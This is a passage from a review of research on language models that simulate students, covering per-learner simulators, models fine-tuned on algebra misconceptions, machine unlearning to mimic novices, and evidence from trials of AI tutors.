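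The highest achievable error score is unknown. Even a perfect model of a pupil would fall short of 100%, because the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. The 19% isn't the upper limit. Models usually reproduce an error once a prompt describes it, but this summary covered the whole dialogue, so GPT-4.1 still had to work out which turn each mistake belonged to.

Three people with experience teaching mathematics checked 190 turns by hand and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They found the same error in 6% of cases for the preference-tuned model, 4% for the plain prompt and 24% for the prompt with the summary. Those figures fit 3, 2 and 12 matches out of 49, so the tuned model and the plain prompt differ by a single answer.

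To compute the knowledge measure, the researchers also trained a model to predict whether a pupil would answer the tutor's next question correctly, without showing it that question. Its AUROC was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding a personality profile raised this to 0.66, but the profile was drawn from the full dialogue, including later turns. Training on student data therefore made the model only modestly able to predict which answers would be right, at least when it couldn't see the question.

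### One simulator per learner

The tuned models also replied in much the same way to every pupil, though some real pupils were chatty and others terse. *StudentSim*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, deals with this by training a separate simulator for each learner. But most learners leave few records. In the study's collection of essays by learners of English, the median learner wrote three.

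Training has two stages. The first trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on records pooled from many learners, so that it can learn common mistakes and the usual form of an answer. The second continues training on one learner's records. The researchers tested 60 learners across three subjects, always on work done later than the training data. The table shows the amount of data and two scores, each from 0 to 1.

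| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners in the pooled stage | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Records in the pooled stage | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Learners with their own simulator | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Records per learner in the second stage | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Fidelity, trained simulators | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness, trained simulators | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
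| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's response matches the learner's own, and each subject has a different test for it. In chess, the simulator has to predict the exact move a player made. In one position, three players chose three different moves, and each player's simulator predicted that player's move.

The large lead over GPT-5.4 in chess partly reflects unequal information. The trained simulators' prompts listed five likely moves with probabilities from Maia2, a program that predicts how people of a given strength play. GPT-5.4's prompt did not include these. Maia2 alone scored 0.45, so the increase from that score to 0.51 better indicates what the training added.

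In English writing, the simulator writes an essay, and a grammar checker counts the errors in it and in the learner's own essay. For two error rates a and b, the similarity is

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

Half of the fidelity score comes from how similar the simulator's total error rate is to the learner's. If the learner makes ten errors per 100 words and the simulator makes six, the similarity is 0.6. The other half is the average similarity over seven types of error, such as misspelling and grammar. Because the score compares only error rates, a simulator could misspell entirely different words from the learner and still get full marks.

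In the mathematics test, a model chooses between four options: the student's own answer and three that other students often gave. The trained simulators chose the student's answer 64% of the time. But 70.6% of the students' answers were correct, so a program that always picked the correct answer would have done better than both the simulators and GPT-5.4. The score also combines students' right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the simulators predicted a student's error.

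The 15 mathematics simulators may also be almost the same model, with most of their differences coming from the student's profile in the prompt. The second stage updated the model's parameters only three times, and these updates were deliberately small because they fell within a warm-up period meant to last 30 updates.

The pooled stage seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the 100 chess players' records with one player's records repeated 100 times, keeping the number of updates the same, average fidelity for three players fell from 0.51 to 0.46. This suggests that other people's mistakes help to predict one person's.

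### A student who always takes the hint

The responsiveness score measures how often the simulator gives a correct answer after a tutor comments on a wrong one. The simulator reads the problem, the learner's answer and the tutor's guidance, then answers again. In chess, the correct answer is the move that a chess engine ranks best.

The score doesn't compare the simulator with what the real learner did next, because the data don't record that. The chess players had no tutor and the mathematics records include no explanations, so language models wrote the guidance for both afterwards. For English writing, the researchers turned teachers' corrections into guidance. The training records in all three subjects end with the correct answer, so the simulators learned to answer correctly after guidance.

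A simulated student who understood every explanation would get a perfect responsiveness score, and one who stayed confused would lose points, even if the real student would have stayed confused too. After Socratic guidance, which asks leading questions without naming the move, the chess simulators found the engine's best move 76% of the time. Many real players who had just blundered would probably do worse. *StudentSim* justifies the measure by arguing that a tutor in training needs a student who responds to guidance, and it leaves real students' reactions to future studies. That is reasonable for a training signal, but it makes the score poor evidence that the simulators resemble real students. The measure also builds in something like the expert blind spot, the assumption that an explanation which leads to the right answer will get the learner there.

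This responsiveness is easy to add. The chess simulator scored 0.17 when the pooled training data contained no guidance and 0.83 when guidance made up 2.5% of the records, while fidelity hardly changed.

The mathematics scores may also be less stable than they look. On a sample of 315 records, the same trained model scored 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in the next. The researchers attribute this to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly equal answers the model picks, and report that results are stable on the full set of 879 records. But these changes should both raise and lower the score and partly cancel out, so a 39-point difference is surprisingly large.

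### Training a chess tutor on a simulated student

The researchers also used a simulator to train a tutor by reinforcement learning. The tutor model comments on a real player's bad move, the simulated student reads the comment and chooses again, and the tutor earns a reward if the new move is better:

reward = tanh(improvement / 500) × style factor × accuracy factor

The engine measures improvement in hundredths of a pawn. An improvement of five pawns gives tanh(1), or 0.76, before multiplying by the other two factors. The style factor is 1 if a classifier is certain that the comment is Socratic and about 0.14 if the classifier is certain that the comment isn't. The accuracy factor falls when the comment seems to describe the board wrongly.

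Eight competitive chess players then rated comments from three tutors without knowing which tutor wrote each comment. One tutor had no reinforcement learning, one had it with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one had it with the trained simulator playing the student.

| Tutor | Comments without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
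| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The trained simulator's tutor did best on all three ratings, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more realistic student. The reward based on GPT-5.4 had neither the style factor nor the accuracy factor. The raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, which is what the style factor rewarded, and the accuracy factor penalised the kind of error counted in the first rating. Quality of guidance is therefore the fairest comparison, and the difference there was 0.23 points.

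*StudentSim* argues that a closed model like GPT-5.4 can't supply the two extra factors because they depend on reading a model's internal activity. But both factors assess only the tutor's comment, so the researchers could have computed them with their own simulator and multiplied them by GPT-5.4's move score. Without that comparison, the better tutor's advantage may come more from the extra factors than from the simulated student.

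The tutor experiment also used the pooled simulator, so it did not test the value of simulating individuals. No learners took part, so nobody knows whether the comments would improve anyone's chess.

### Teaching a model one misconception

Real student records contain many different errors, each fairly rare, so a more direct approach is to train a model on many examples of one misconception. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, using a program that generates algebra problems and step-by-step solutions. The program can solve each problem correctly or apply one of 20 faulty rules taken from studies of schoolchildren published between 1984 and 1990.

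Multiplying out the bracket in 7x = 3(2x + 5) correctly gives 7x = 6x + 15, so x is 15. A pupil who multiplies only the first term by 3 gets 7x = 6x + 5 and concludes that x is 5.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions until it solved at least 90% of problems. They then trained copies of it on one misconception each. Most copies learned the faulty rule from 400 to 800 examples, whereas the model had needed 2,000 examples per type of equation to learn correct solutions.

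But the copies also got worse at equations where the faulty rule doesn't apply. A pupil who mishandles brackets can still solve 3x + 4 = 10, and a realistic simulation should too. Sonkar and colleagues fixed this by mixing correct solutions into the training data. For some misconceptions, one correct example for every four faulty ones was enough.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, by mostly the same team, repeated the experiment with three models from different developers and found the same pattern. With correct examples mixed in, the Llama model reproduced the misconception 90 to 95% of the time and largely recovered its accuracy on other equations.

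The team also trained models on ten misconceptions at once. Unlike the earlier models, these learned the faulty rules without losing the ability to solve problems correctly when trained on 100 to 800 examples of each misconception. Their accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%, with no correct examples added.

A model trained on one misconception should make that error whenever the rule applies, as a pupil would. A model trained on many should be able to produce any of them or solve the problem correctly, depending on the request, as a good teacher can. The researchers suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. Another possibility is that several of the ten rules apply to the same equations, so the model has to rely on the request to determine which one to use. It may then learn to produce errors only on request, whereas a model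 trained on one error can make it everywhere.

Both kinds of model needed training examples that included the steps. When the researchers trained them on final answers alone, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. According to the researchers, a wrong final answer doesn't show where the error entered. But a model trained to give only an answer must also do all the algebra without writing out the steps, which is hard for a small model even when the method is correct. Some of the failure may therefore come from faulty arithmetic rather than from not learning the misconception.

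School tests usually record only the answer, which is a problem for anyone using real data. *StudentSim* used records of this kind for mathematics. The tutoring dialogues contain some intermediate steps, but in turns of about four words, which may be one reason the tuned models so rarely made the same mistake as the student.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. With 80 examples of each misconception, the model reached 90% accuracy on only one of the ten, and a single class would rarely supply even that many examples. The generated pupils are also more consistent than real ones, because the program applies a faulty rule whenever it fits.

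### Removing knowledge

A model might simulate a beginner better if it didn't know the subject. Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using multiple-choice questions about Python.

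The researchers chose 16 concepts, such as functions and lists, for the model to forget. They trained it on up to 903 questions about these concepts, moving it away from the correct answer to each question and towards three plausible wrong ones. They also trained it on 441 other questions to preserve its other knowledge. On new questions about the chosen concepts, the original model answered about 85% correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 75% under the mildest version of the training and below 50% under the strongest ones.

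The model's accuracy then rose when the researchers retrained it on the forgotten answers, and also when they trained it on explanations from another language model that coached it. Neither method fully restored its accuracy. Because its improvement depends on the lesson, the model is more suitable than a prompted one for practising teaching.

Song and colleagues used no real students' answers. The wrong options came from question writers and a language model, so a score below 50% shows that the model often fails, but not that it fails the way beginners do. A beginner's wrong answers follow from what the beginner believes, and training a model to prefer three wrong options doesn't give it those beliefs. The low score also can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or has only learned to avoid the right answer.

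### Which model to start from

All the studies above started from models already tuned as assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model is a better starting point. They trained Llama models to simulate chatbot users, not students, by writing the user's side of a conversation from a one-line summary of what the user wanted. They had 343,951 conversations between real people and ChatGPT, far more data than any of the student studies.

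They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty from pre-training. A perplexity of 10 means giving every actual token a probability of one in ten, so lower is better. The table shows results for new users from WildChat, the collection used for training, and for PRISM, a second collection that was not.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, base | 29.1 | 53.5 |
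| 1 billion, assistant | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| 1 billion, trained on users | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 8 billion, base | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| 8 billion, assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| 8 billion, trained on users | 4.3 | 7.4 |

Before any training on user data, the base models were worse than the assistants at predicting user messages. Binz and colleagues found the opposite, but they left out the chat formatting, which is common in an assistant's training data and rare in a base model's.

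After training on user data, the order reversed, and models that started as base models did better than those that started as assistants. The larger model did better than the smaller one when both started as base models, but worse when both started as assistants, with a perplexity of 27.3 against 18.5. A base model may need training to learn the format, but it has fewer assistant habits to unlearn.

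Naous and colleagues go further in their abstract, stating that better assistants make worse simulators, but the evidence for that is mixed. They used six other measures, such as how varied the opening messages are and whether the simulator ends the conversation when the real user did. In their table, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of the six, and the larger Llama assistant beat the smaller one on three, though two of those leads were tiny. These results support only the weaker claim that a better assistant is not reliably a better simulator.

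The clearest failure came in a test where the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needed to ask wouldn't know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied one in 61% of these conversations. The larger model trained on user data did so in 6%. A simulated pupil that behaved like GPT-4o would solve the problem as soon as a tutor asked what it thought.

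### New students, subjects and errors

A useful simulator has to work for learners it wasn't trained on. The best evidence that training transfers to new people comes from the user models, which predicted unfamiliar users well even in a second collection of conversations. In mathematics tutoring, the gains in style carried over to new dialogues, but the models mostly reproduced the habits of an average pupil. *StudentSim* tested its individual simulators only on later work by the same learners, and it has only the pooled model for a learner with no records. Its English learners were also unusually active, averaging 92 essays each, so the results may not hold for someone who has written three.

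There is little evidence of transfer to new subjects. *StudentSim* used the same training method in chess, English and mathematics, but trained a separate model for each, and the tutoring study covered only mathematics. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better on unfamiliar tasks, but hardly any of those tasks involved learning a school subject.

The misconception studies show that a model trained on a faulty rule can apply it to equations with new numbers, but not that a model trained on some misconceptions can predict others. A researcher could test this by training a model on ten faulty rules and checking whether it assigns a higher probability to an eleventh rule that real pupils use than to an arbitrary mistake. If it did, the model would have learned something general about how beginners go wrong.

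Think-alouds could supply, in learners' own words, the steps that most student records lack. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a simulated student on them, and the ten students in Borchers and colleagues' experiment would be too few. But larger collections are now practical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and mapped the order in which each person tried ideas, agreeing moderately well with human coders. The players were solving a puzzle rather than learning a subject, so their false starts are not misconceptions. Similar recordings of several hundred pupils working on fractions or chemistry would be closer to the data needed to train a simulated student.

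## What follows for AI tutors, tests and teacher training

A model's misjudgement of learners matters when it affects how they are taught or tested. A tutoring program may use its estimate of a student to decide when to give a hint, a test writer may use a model's estimates to choose questions, and a teacher who practises with a simulated pupil may bring habits from that practice into a real classroom.

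### When to take away the hints

Suppose a tutor withdraws hints whenever the predicted chance of success on the next step passes 0.8. With the extended context, GPT-4.1's forecasts for the chemistry students averaged 0.83, so this tutor would withdraw hints on an average step, which students got right only about 36% of the time. Their success rate could be even lower without help, because the students in the study could ask for hints.

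Even with the average corrected, the tutor would still choose badly between steps. Suppose it withdrew hints only from the 36% of steps with the highest forecasts. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.57. If its forecasts follow a bell curve both for steps students get right and for steps they get wrong, students would succeed on about 42% of the chosen steps, compared with 36% if the tutor chose steps at random.

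A tutor can recover from this mistake because it sees the student fail and can bring the hints back. Misreading a student's error is harder to correct. Suppose a child writes 35 for 52 − 27 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A tutor might assume a slip and ask the child to check the working, but the child applies the same rule and gets 35 again. If the tutor then shows the full solution and moves on to 58 − 23, where the faulty rule gives the right answer, it may wrongly conclude that the child has learned to subtract.

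### Training a tutor on a student who learns too easily

Developers also train and test tutors on simulated students, and then the tutor may never see a real student fail.

Suppose a clear explanation leads 60% of real pupils to the right answer and a poor one leads 20%. A simulated pupil that already knows the subject might succeed 95% of the time after the clear explanation and 90% after the poor one. By a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 20 real pupils or about 430 simulated conversations for each explanation.

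A serious risk of training an AI tutor with simulated pupils is that they do better with an explanation that is worse for real beginners. If the tutor leaves out a step that beginners need, a pupil simulated by a similar model can fill it in. Training might then reward the tutor for leaving the step out, and a test with the same simulated pupil would show an improvement. Running more simulated conversations is easy, but it would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

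Existing simulators have some of the features that would cause this. GPT-4o often gave answers that the user it was playing should not have known, and the chess simulators learned from records that always ended with the correct move. Neither study tested whether a tutor trained on simulated students like these teaches real students worse. A developer could easily check for the problem by giving the simulated student a useless explanation. If the student improves anyway, its improvement is a poor measure of teaching.

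### What simulated lessons look like

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Real Is AI Tutoring?*, compared simulated lessons with real ones on the same mathematics problems. In the real lessons, university volunteers trained to ask questions instead of giving answers tutored fifth-graders in Yunnan, China, online and one to one. The researchers kept 49 dialogues and gave GPT-4o the problem and the main teaching approach from each. GPT-4o played the teacher, the student and a supervisor who monitored quality and decided who spoke next. This set-up came from earlier work on generating training data for tutors.

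The researchers then sorted what teachers and students said into ten types. The table shows the average share of a dialogue that six of these types took up.

| Type | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher asks a question | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| Teacher explains | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Teacher comments on the student's performance | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| Student gives a factual answer | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Student gives a minimal reply, such as "okay" | 22.3% | 14.7% |
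| Student says "I don't know" or stays silent | 2.4% | 0.8% |

Minimal replies made up about two-thirds of what the simulated students said, compared with 43% for real students. Factual answers made up about a quarter of what the simulated students said, compared with half for real students.

These simulated students mostly agreed with a teacher who explained things, whereas GPT-4.1 in the chemistry study gave full solutions. Neither kind of student gives a tutor much chance to hear a beginner's mistake. However, the researchers recorded the form of each simulated student's reply, not whether it was correct, so their study can't show whether these students knew too much.

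The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers used a GPT model to tidy the real transcripts, which may have removed some of the hesitations. GPT-4o also played both teacher and student, so the simulated students may have said "okay" so often because the simulated teacher explained too much. A human teacher who asked better questions might have drawn fuller answers from the same simulated student.

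### Teachers who practise on simulated pupils

A trainee teacher who explains something to a pupil like this will probably hear "okay" and may think the explanation worked. A simulated pupil that corrects itself after any hint would mislead the trainee in a similar way. In both cases the trainee gets little practice with a child who listens politely and then repeats the same mistake.

Giving the simulated pupil a specific misconception should help, since models follow a stated misconception much better than an instruction to act like a weak pupil. The trainer should also specify what would change the pupil's mind, and check that the pupil doesn't give up the misconception after a poor explanation. Records of real pupils' mistakes are a safer source for the misconception than an experienced teacher's guess.

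Teachers may still find simulated pupils useful for practising how to word a question or respond to a wrong answer without giving the solution away. Real student work, like the work used in Nathan's workshop for algebra teachers, looks more promising for learning what pupils find hard.

### Writing test questions

More than a quarter of American schoolteachers regularly use AI to make quizzes, according to a Gallup survey cited in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025). Ekaterina Kochmar's team asked models to answer as average pupils in a given grade. She told Sparks that teachers should not yet rely on unmodified models to imitate pupils' ability at a particular level.

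A model can still draft questions and rank them roughly by difficulty, but teachers need pupils' answers to find out how many will get each question right. Answers from even one class help. If half of all pupils can answer a question, the share in a class of 30 will usually be within about 18 percentage points of 50%, a smaller error than that of GPT-4.1's probability forecasts in chemistry.

Wrong options need a similar check. If nobody finds two of the three wrong options tempting, a pupil who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right instead of 25%. A teacher can avoid this by first asking the question without options and then using the most common wrong answers as the wrong options. A model could help sort the answers.

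Misjudged difficulty poses the greatest risk in a class test that counts towards a grade and that no pupil has tried before. Developers of major exams usually try out questions on real test-takers before counting them towards scores, and a teacher who uses a quiz only to plan the next lesson will soon notice if it was too hard.

### Starting from what students did

A model can use records of students' work instead of simulating students. Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, used quiz results from five online courses with 3,802 enrolments by students at a Mexican medical school. They divided the students on each course into three successive groups and used the scores to find topics that were among the hardest for at least two of the groups.

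For each question on these topics, they gave GPT-4o the correct answer with an explanation, the most common wrong answer on first attempts, and the lecture transcript. They then asked it what misconception might explain the wrong answer. One question was about a cancer treatment in which antibodies release a brake on T cells, a type of immune cell. The most common wrong answer was a vaccine that stimulates T cells directly, and GPT-4o suggested that students were confusing the two ways of activating these cells. The misconception analysis for all five courses cost about a dollar.

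Two subject experts, both co-authors of the study, rated the suggested misconceptions for 48 questions in immunology and physiology, and gave 45 of them the top mark. Only one expert rated each question, and nobody asked the students what they had been thinking. The experts judged whether a student could plausibly hold the misconception, so they could share the model's blind spot. Parker and Zavala-Cerna acknowledge that showing the model one wrong answer may lead it to rationalise that answer and overlook other misconceptions. Some students may have misread the instructions, but a model prompted for a misconception will tend to produce one anyway.

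The method is still promising, because the records show which wrong answer is common and the model only has to suggest why students give it. A teacher can test the suggestion by writing a new question on which the misconception would lead to a particular wrong answer.

Records can also help a tutor respond to mistakes. Experts leave out many steps when they describe what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those steps from what experts wrote. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations with children in grades one to five. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow.

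The researchers recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and gave them different kinds of guidance, with 85 to 99 people in each group. Each person replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the average score fell below that of expert teachers.

| Guidance | Gap between experts and novices |
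|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Three-step framework from interviews with four expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices matched the experts on this measure when they were given guidance from the conversations, but not when they were given the experts' own framework. GPT-4o's general knowledge wasn't enough either, since the guidance it wrote without the conversations did no better than the framework.

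However, the advantage over the experts' framework was in caring, where the gap was 0.82 points smaller, and there was no reliable difference in usefulness. The guidance from the conversations was for tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was only one of ten possible strategies. Understanding what the child got wrong should mostly affect usefulness, so the study is weak evidence that GPT-4o recovered what experts know about children's errors. Experienced tutors' ratings also agreed less with GPT-4o's on usefulness (a correlation of 0.54) than on caring (0.79). No children read the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have learned more from them.

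### Does the blind spot harm learning?

There is some reason to expect harm, since pupils in Sadler's study of science teachers learned more about questions with a popular wrong answer when their teacher could identify it. But trials of AI tutors and other AI teaching tools reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- In Sierra Leone, according to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.
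- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year in 18 Tennessee middle schools, about what the same practice software achieves without its AI tutor.
- Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found that access to a tutor at a large American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.
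- Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found that exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes.

These results measure scores, grades and participation, but not how well the AI judged its students, so they can't show whether misjudgements affected learning.

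In the Sierra Leone trial, Google analysed every conversation and classed 76% of the tutor's messages as guiding questions and 2% as direct solutions. But a guiding question can still be far too hard for the student. Students also shared devices in pairs, so the researchers could not link the conversations to individual students' test results.

Stronger students gained more in that trial. A student who started one standard deviation below average is estimated to gain about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.45 for one who started equally far above average. A tutor that misjudged beginners could produce this pattern, but so could many other things. Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading played a part, although reading scores at the start of the trial did not predict who would benefit more.

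In Tennessee, the tutor had few chances to misjudge students. The typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. At the American university, participation in the courses' online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students may have done worse because they did less of their other coursework, regardless of how well the tutor understood them.

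The trial across 19 universities fits the idea that AI works better when someone who knows the students decides how to use it. Four of the 25 instructors who used AI said they read chat logs to see where students were struggling. But instructors also added practice questions, simulations and help outside office hours, and the trial was too small to show which of these worked.

In a more direct test, a tutor would record its forecast before each student's answer. Researchers could then randomly assign some students to a tutor that acts on its own forecasts and others to the same tutor with forecasts corrected using earlier students' results. If the second group did better on a later exam taken without the tutor, that would be good evidence that the tutor's misjudgments had caused the first group to learn less.
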